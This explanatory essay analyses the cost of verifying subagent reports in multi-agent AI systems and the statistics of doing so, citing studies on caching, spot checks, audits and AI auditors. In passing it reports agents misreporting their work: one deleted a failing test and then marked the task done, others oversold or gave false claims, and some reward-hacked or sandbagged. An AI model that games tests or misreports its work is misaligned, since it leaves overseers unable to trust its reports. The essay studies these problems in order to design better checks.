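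A new report goes at the end of the conversation, so the orchestrator can still reuse everything before it. But if the orchestrator deletes old evidence, the model has to reprocess everything after the deletion. Suppose it deletes the 28,800 tokens of reports and evidence, and 100,000 tokens of work follow them. Reprocessing that work costs 50 cents instead of 2, while the deletion saves about 0.6 cents per turn. Recovering the money would take more than 80 turns, so the reason to delete evidence is to make room in the context.

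Deletion can also remove something the agent still needs. Anthropic calls clearing old tool results one of the safest ways to shorten a context. But in *Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026), coding agents solved fewer tasks when only the five latest tool results stayed in each agent's context. This happened in all four combinations of system and model tested, and the agents also used more energy because they had to look up what they had lost. Five results is a severe limit, and a pointer to a saved copy would have made the lost material easier to recover.

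Waiting for a subagent can be expensive too. For customers who pay by API key, Claude Code's cache expires by default after five minutes without a request. If an orchestrator with 100,000 tokens of context waits six minutes for a subagent, its next turn costs about 50 cents instead of 2 cents. That delay costs almost as much as attaching evidence to all 160 claims. Operators can pay a higher storage price for a cache that lasts an hour.

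### Letting software copy the evidence

A subagent can supply full evidence without writing it out. Cho and colleagues built a search subagent, the Librarian, for multi-agent code repair systems. When the orchestrator asks where something is, the Librarian answers with short commands, each naming a file and a range of lines. A tool runs the commands and gives those lines to the orchestrator.

The orchestrator still has to read the excerpts, but no model has to retype them. In the worked example, this would cut the cost of full evidence from 78 cents to about 36.

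To measure how many tokens the short answers saved, Cho and colleagues removed them and left the rest of the Librarian unchanged. Over 100 tasks, output rose by 17,400 tokens per task in HyperAgent and 3,400 in BOAD, both multi-agent systems. HyperAgent with the complete Librarian had averaged 26,300 output tokens per task on a larger set of tasks. Without the short answers, HyperAgent solved three more tasks and BOAD two more, differences small enough to be chance.

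Generating tokens also uses far more energy than reading them. In one of the setups Cho and colleagues measured, each output token took about 3,500 millijoules of GPU energy, compared with 34 for a new input token and 2 for a cached one. Their models had only 27 and 35 billion parameters, so the ratios may differ for larger ones.

Research systems can do the same with web sources. Hirsch and colleagues describe how each researcher's note in AI-Q normally arrives with raw search snippets appended, which software assembles from a list of the cited pages. Dropping the rest of the note made AI-Q's citations more accurate and gave the orchestrator less to read.

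### Checks that return only a verdict

The orchestrator doesn't have to read evidence that something else can check. Suppose a checker reads all the evidence and returns a 5-token verdict on each claim. Each report then adds 1,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context: 900 for the claims and pointers and 100 for the 20 verdicts. Eight reports add 8,000 tokens, compared with 13,200 if the orchestrator opens five pointers per report. The checker also covers all 160 claims instead of the 40 the orchestrator would have checked.

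If plain code checks the claims, for example by searching saved pages for quotations, the total cost with caching is about 20 cents. If Claude Haiku 4.5 checks them instead, it reads 28,800 tokens and writes 800, which adds about 3 cents. Instructions and reasoning would add more, but even 200 tokens of reasoning per claim would cost only 16 cents. The proofs in signed messages are much longer than the claims, but they don't need to enter a model's context either.

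The checker should receive the claims and evidence without the orchestrator's history. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* points out that 100,000 tokens into a conversation with Opus, asking Haiku an easy question costs more than asking Opus, even though Haiku is the cheaper model, because each model has its own cache and Haiku would have to process the whole conversation.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measured how many tokens a checker saves by reading less. Its system, AgentAuditor, compares the reasoning of several agents and examines only the points where they diverge. It used 973 tokens per question, while a judge that read the complete reasoning used 1,762.

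A verdict doesn't include the source's wording, so if a checker accepts a quotation but misses the qualifier in the next sentence, the orchestrator will miss the qualifier too unless it follows the pointer to the source.

### The case for sharing full transcripts

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued for the opposite approach, advising developers to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

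Yan's example is a Flappy Bird clone. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that doesn't match it, and a third agent has to combine them. Copying the original request to both subagents doesn't solve the problem, because each makes decisions that the other can't see. The argument is mainly about keeping agents' work consistent, but it also applies to evidence. A subagent chooses what to quote in its report, while its transcript also shows the failed test runs and which files it never opened.

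The main objection is that transcripts take up too much room. At 50,000 tokens each, eight transcripts would fill 40% of a context window of 1 million tokens, and twenty would fill all of it. If every agent received everything, token use would grow even faster. *Token Coherence* (2026) calculates it as the number of agents times the number of steps times the size of the shared material. For eight agents, ten steps and 400,000 tokens of transcripts, that is 32 million tokens.

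Caching helps more when an orchestrator passes context to a subagent than when the subagent passes context back. Claude Code can start a subagent as a fork, which inherits the orchestrator's entire conversation and reads it from the orchestrator's cache. But when a subagent returns its transcript, the orchestrator has to process it as new text, because the text before it is now different.

Yan acknowledged that the full history often doesn't fit in a context window, and suggested using a model to compress it into key details and decisions. This compression is hard to do well, and it produces another summary that an orchestrator would need some way to check.

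Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents* (2026), Yan still recommended sharing as much context as possible but reported that Cognition's code reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the agent that wrote the code. It caught an average of two bugs per set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. Yan gave no figures for a reviewer with shared context, so the size of the advantage is unknown. One explanation was that the reviewer had to work backward from the code and could question things the first agent had taken for granted. Another was that it had less to read. Yan listed passing context between agents "without drowning the receiver" as an open problem.

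Storing the transcript and having the report reference the relevant parts keeps most of the benefit of including it in full. The orchestrator can then open the failed test run without reading the other 49,000 tokens.

### Do long contexts still make models less accurate?

A longer context can make an orchestrator perform worse, although the evidence for current models is thin. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 direct teams of robots on simulated rescues. With the full history in its context, the orchestrator used 1.16 million tokens per run and achieved 83.1% of the rescues. With a summary of the current state, it used 410,000 tokens and achieved 98.1%. The summary also selected and organized the information, so the shorter length may not account for all of the improvement.

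A broader test, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), asked 26 mostly older models questions about documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 were less accurate with the longer documents, and most also made up more answers. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of made-up answers, for example, rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

The kind of text may matter more than the amount. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five very small models. Four of them stayed at least 97% accurate with up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler, but lost most of their accuracy when a few sentences contradicted the evidence. Evidence from several subagents is seldom neutral filler, because the passages concern the same subject and sometimes disagree. The orchestrator needs the conflicting passages, so it makes sense to keep them and remove only duplicates and irrelevant text. Much larger models may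 handle conflicting text better.

Giving a model too little context can also lower its accuracy. *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant, summarized passages before answering questions to save tokens, but the summaries left out numbers needed for the answers. Its developers went back to supplying the full text, even though this used more tokens.

*Knows* (2026) had four models answer questions about 15 papers from structured records that listed each paper's statements and evidence. With the complete records, the models were as accurate as with the PDFs (59%) and used 55% fewer tokens. Removing the evidence reduced accuracy by two percentage points. A model may need little evidence to understand a report, but these questions didn't test whether it could detect a false one.

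### How long the orchestrator waits

If a subagent writes 60 tokens per second, writing out evidence for 20 claims takes 50 seconds, while writing pointers takes 5. Eight subagents writing out their evidence in parallel would still add only about 50 seconds.

Pointers move some of the delay to the orchestrator, which has to fetch the evidence before checking it. Anthropic notes that fetching information when an agent needs it is slower than supplying it in advance, and suggests that some agents do best with a mixture of the two. A subagent could include the evidence for its two or three most important claims in the report and use pointers for the rest.

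Waiting for other agents can take much longer. In 2025, the lead agent in Anthropic's Research system waited for every subagent in a group to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole job. Thorough checking can take longer still, as with the verifier that made agents' runs about ten times as long.

### What teams of agents cost

Anthropic reported in 2025 that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats. By those figures, a multi-agent system used nearly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent.

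A more recent comparison, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each build 50 web applications, both alone and as the leader of a team, at two levels of reasoning effort. A leader could run up to five subagents at once. The score is the average share of an application's tests that passed.

| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Cost per application | Median time | Cost ratio |
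|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12 → 12 min | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38 → 28 min | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20 → 27 min | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 75 → 174 min | 5.1 |

A team cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as one agent, depending on the setup. Only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort had a statistically significant improvement in score. Each setup ran only once.

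These costs come from running teams, not from attaching evidence. Vals AI attributes most of the extra spending to subagents re-reading their own contexts. In the most expensive setup, the subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, while the leader read 17 million. Even if evidence had doubled the leader's reading, the team's total reading would have risen by only about 7%.

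A team of agents doesn't always cost more than a single agent. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which subagents can pause to ask the orchestrator for different tools or instructions. Each message includes the key tool outputs that support the request. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this system solved 11 percentage points more of the tasks in one benchmark than a single agent did, at 36% lower cost. Subagents had much less to re-read because they had only the tools they needed. The system achieved these savings even with evidence in the messages, but the comparison doesn't show how much that evidence added to the cost.

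To measure that cost, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without evidence. They would also have to count the tokens in the agents' prompts as well as those passed between agents. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a system's bill can rise even as its agents exchange fewer tokens, because their prompts have grown longer. The Librarian experiment comes closest to such a test, but it compares two ways of delivering the same excerpts and has no version without them.

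We can make a rough estimate from the worked example. Suppose each subagent builds up its 50,000 tokens over 25 turns of 2,000 tokens each. With caching, reading alone would cost about 37 cents per subagent, or $3 for all eight. Evidence inside the reports would add about 22% to that, and pointers about 2%. The true shares would be smaller, because the $3 leaves out everything the subagents write while they work.

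## How much should an orchestrator check?

An orchestrator should check a claim when the expected benefit of checking outweighs the effort. The benefit depends on how likely the claim is to be false, how often the check catches such errors, and how much harm a false claim would do. The effort includes investigating true claims that the check wrongly flags.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a claim has a chance *p* of being false. If it is false, the check catches it with a chance *d* and avoids a loss of *L*. If it is true, the check still flags it with a chance *f*, and clearing up the false alarm costs *R*. The check itself costs *c* either way. It pays when:

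`p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R`

The table applies this to two claims from the call-site report. Claim 1 is that 23 lines under src/ contain the name `legacyAuthorize`, and the orchestrator can check it by rerunning the search. Claim 5 is that changing the name is enough to migrate each call. To check that, an agent has to run the old and new functions on many combinations of users and permissions and compare the results. The numbers are illustrative.

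| Quantity | Rerun the search | Compare the two functions |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance the claim is false | 5% | 20% |
| *d*, chance the check catches a false claim | 95% | 80% |
| *L*, loss avoided | $50 | $1,000 |
| *c*, cost of the check | $0.02 | $10 |
| *f*, chance of flagging a true claim | 0% | 10% |
| *R*, cost of a false alarm | – | $25 |
| Expected saving (*p* × *d* × *L*) | $2.38 | $160 |
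| Expected cost | $0.02 | $12 |

Rerunning the search would be worth the cost even if only one such claim in 2,000 were false. The comparison is worth it if a mistake would cost more than $75 (12 ÷ 0.16). A wrong permission on a live service could easily cost that much, but one in a prototype that nobody uses probably wouldn't.

*L* should include only the harm that this check prevents. If the test suite would catch the mistake before release anyway, *L* is just the harm caused by finding it later.

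Nobody knows *p* for a single claim, but past reports give a starting point. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of coding reports. If each report makes four claims, as the typical report did in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, and errors are independent, about 11% of claims are false or unsupported. An orchestrator should assume a higher rate for inferred claims and a lower one for claims that a program has already matched to a record.

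### What spot checks find

Suppose a report makes 20 claims and 2 of them are false. If the orchestrator checks 5 at random, the chance that it misses both false claims is 15/20 × 14/19, or about 55%, so it finds at least one about 45% of the time.

| Claims checked, out of 20 | Finds at least one, if the check never misses | Finds at least one, if the check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 37% |
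| 10 | 76% | 65% |
| 15 | 95% | 85% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% |

If an orchestrator checks five of a report's 20 claims at random and all five pass, that is weak evidence about the other 15 but good evidence that the report isn't mostly wrong. If 10 of the 20 claims were false, all five checks would pass less than 2% of the time.

When a claim fails, the orchestrator should check more of the report, because errors often share a cause. A broken tool or a skipped folder can make ten claims false. Suppose nine reports in ten contain 1 false claim out of 20, and the tenth contains 10. Before any check, a claim has a 9.5% chance of being false. If the first claim checked is false, there is a 53% chance that the report is one of the bad ones, and the chance that any other claim in it is false rises to 25%. At that rate, some checks that were not worth the effort before become worthwhile. The orchestrator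 should next check claims that came from the same source or command as the failed one, and any that rest on it.

Claims are rarely equally important, but random checks are as likely to cover a minor claim as a major one. If a conclusion depends on four of the 20 claims, five random checks include all four in only about one report in 1,000. The orchestrator should check those four first and pick the fifth at random, in case there is a problem it didn't think to look for. To find the important claims, it can ask whether it would do anything differently if a claim were false. In the call-site report, a developer has to change every call whichever folder it is in, so the claim that all 23 lines are under src/auth/ can wait.

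### Does the threat of an audit keep agents honest?

If subagents reported more carefully because they might be checked, a few random checks would improve the whole report. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested this idea in a simulation with two GPT-4.1 agents. A trader proposes trades, and a risk manager approves or rejects them. The trader knows its real purpose and the real risk, and can attach up to four structured claims and a short explanation, with a penalty for each word. The risk manager audits some proposals by checking one to four of their claims.

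In their model, a trader gains *V* by getting a bad proposal approved and loses *P* if an audit catches it. If a lie takes as much effort to write as the truth, lying has no expected gain once the chance of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *P*). The table shows what happened when the risk manager audited 30% of proposals.

| Gain, penalty | Detection rate needed to deter lying | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
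|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2, 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1, 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

In this simulation, something other than the audits kept bad approvals low. Bańka and Chudziak interpret the low rates as a sign that audits deterred lying. But with audits on 30% of proposals, the chance of detection could not exceed 30%, so by their formula lying should have been the better strategy in the first two rows. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% when the trader attached claims and the risk manager never audited them.

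The structured claims had a much larger effect than the audits. The risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline proposals that came with claims, and at most 9% of those without. All of these proposals were within the limits, so it should have approved them all. The design accounts for part of the gap, because under its rules the risk manager had to reject most borderline proposals without claims. Auditing every proposal slightly lowered the two agents' combined payoff, from 1.64 to 1.54.

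Bańka and Chudziak also found that checking one random claim was about as safe as checking all four, with bad approvals at 0.6% and 1.0% respectively. However, none of the one-claim audits found a problem, while 26% of the four-claim audits did. If each of those four-claim audits had found just one bad claim, the one-claim audits should have found a problem about 6% of the time. Perhaps some inconsistencies appear only when the risk manager compares two claims. Whatever the reason, because the one-claim audits caught nothing, their low rate of bad approvals is not a reason to rely on them.

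The threat of a spot check deters only an agent that has something to lose. A subagent usually stops once it returns its report, so it can't be penalized for a lie in a later job. An orchestrator should therefore use spot checks to find errors, without assuming that the checks make the unchecked claims more accurate.

### False alarms

The simulation assumed that audits never make mistakes, but real checkers do. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had five models check transcripts of agents at work for reward hacking and for sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. The transcripts came from MALT, a collection labeled by human reviewers and published by METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models.

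At a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A year earlier, METR had reported catching 80% to 90% of misbehavior at the same rate. Researchers had created most of the sandbagging artificially by telling a model to sabotage its task, then editing those instructions out of its reasoning.

A 5% false-alarm rate may be tolerable or overwhelming, depending on how common the fault is. The table shows the expected results if an auditor with that rate checks 10,000 reports and catches 80% of the faults. The two fault rates are close to those Transluce found in public coding sessions for severe overselling and for overselling of any severity.

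| Reports with the fault | Faults caught | False alarms | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| 35% | 2,800 | 325 | 10% |

*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an OpenTools news article about the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common a problem is.

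Such an estimate has to correct for the auditor's mistakes. In the first row of the table, the auditor flags 650 of 10,000 reports, or 6.5%. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates (80% − 5%) gives 2%, the true figure. An orchestrator's developer could use this method to find out which models or kinds of task need more checking. But the result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 4%, the same 6.5% would mean that 3.3% of the reports had the fault.

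An orchestrator can reduce false alarms by running a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the 490 false alarms would fall to about 25, and the 160 catches to 128. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends a similar approach for code review, asking the model to report every problem and then filtering the results in a separate pass, because a model asked only for serious problems may follow the prompt literally and report less.

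Two models reading the same transcript may well make the same mistake. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI agents to analyze about 1,300 transcripts after a hack known as the Hugging Face incident. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses a different method, such as rerunning a command.

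### Which checks to run first

An orchestrator can save the most effort by starting with the cheapest checks:

1. **Plain code checks every claim.** It confirms that the report has the required fields, that quotations occur in the saved pages, that test logs match the delivered commit, and that no tests have disappeared. In one session that Transluce describes, an agent marked "Integration Tests Converted" with a check mark after deleting a test it had failed to convert. Comparing the test names before and after would have shown the deletion.
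2. **A model checks some claims.** It judges whether the evidence supports the claims that the conclusion depends on, a few others chosen at random, and anything suspicious that the code found.
3. **The orchestrator has a few pieces of work redone.** It might rerun the tests in a fresh copy of the code or send a second subagent to repeat a search. These checks suit decisions that are hard to reverse and important claims that are still in doubt.

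A failure at one stage can make the next unnecessary. If a quotation doesn't appear on the page, the orchestrator doesn't need a model to judge whether it supports the claim.

A small model could check every claim for a few cents, so the main reason to check fewer is false alarms. If 16 of 160 claims are false, a judge with the error rates of GPT-5.4-mini, which rejected 18% of good citations and accepted about 14% of bad ones, would flag about 14 false claims and 26 true ones. If it checked only the 40 claims that the conclusion depends on, and 4 of those were false, it would flag about 3 false claims and 6 true ones. The orchestrator could then read the evidence for every flagged claim itself. Checking all 160 may still be reasonable if the orchestrator can resolve a flag by reading one paragraph, but not if a person has to investigate each flag.

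### The case for checking less

As models improve, fewer of their claims are false, but a check costs as much as before. If *p* fell from 20% to 1% in the comparison of the two authorization functions, the loss needed to justify the check would rise from $75 to about $1,560. The check would also catch less if the subagent had already found and fixed the obvious mistakes.

Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 states that the model verifies its own work without being told to, and advises developers to remove instructions such as "use a subagent to verify". It says that removing these instructions, or older harness code that adds separate verification steps, saves tokens "with no loss in quality". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable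 loss on its coding evaluations. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

The evidence partly supports this view. When Opus 5 had subagents in the OverclaimBench experiment, it left only 6 of 100 reviews incomplete, so an orchestrator that checked every review for gaps would usually have found none. But a model that checks its own work can repeat its own misunderstanding, and Cuadron and Gupta give this as the reason passing tests meant so little in their study. When Sun and colleagues added an outside verifier, an agent solved more tasks.

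Anthropic's advice is also narrower than it first appears. The guide gives no figures for the effect on quality, and it credits Opus 5 with "effective writer-verifier patterns", in which one agent checks another's work. Anthropic also kept Claude Code's verification instructions but moved them into a skill, a set of instructions the model loads when needed. The right amount of checking also differs between models. *Prompting best practices* lists progress claims on long runs as a topic in Anthropic's guide to Fable 5, and verification on coding tasks as a topic in its guide to Sonnet 5.5.

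Developers using Opus 5 therefore have good reason to drop general instructions to double-check everything, but much less reason to drop checks written in plain code, which use none of the tokens Anthropic is trying to save. A subagent that tests its own work still has to attach the results.

### The case for delegating less

An orchestrator that does the work itself sees the search results and test output directly, so it has no report to check. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends moving the work of many subagents into the main agent. In comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than a design with subagents, and was often faster and less expensive. The paper also says that agents often lose details when they pass context to each other, and that one customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its multi-agent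 system.

Vals AI's tests suggest the same, since teams of agents always cost more than one agent and seldom scored clearly better. On the large file reviews in OverclaimBench, however, agents found more of the planted defects when they delegated. Those reviews differ from the systems in Anthropic's article, where many companies had copied their organization chart by giving each team its own subagent. Removing those subagents didn't mean asking one agent to read 500 files.

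Anthropic still recommends subagents when a crowded context measurably hurts performance, when tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent struggles to choose the right tools. It also calls subagents effective at verification. An Anthropic engineer describes turning to a multi-agent design for building whole applications after work on prompts and the harness stopped producing gains.

An agent that works alone can still write an inaccurate final report. In OverclaimBench, most incomplete reviews by agents without subagents were misleading too. Delegating less means fewer handoffs between agents, but the user still needs evidence for the final report.

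Delegation makes sense when the work it saves outweighs the work of checking the report plus the expected loss from errors the checks miss. The search for `legacyAuthorize` isn't worth delegating, because it takes one command and the obvious check is to run the same command again. In its sample prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic similarly tells the model not to delegate work it can finish in a handful of tool calls. Comparing the old and new functions is a better job for a subagent. The comparison may take thousands of runs, but if the subagent finds a case where the functions differ, the orchestrator can confirm it with one run. If the subagent finds no difference, the orchestrator needs the list of cases the subagent tried.
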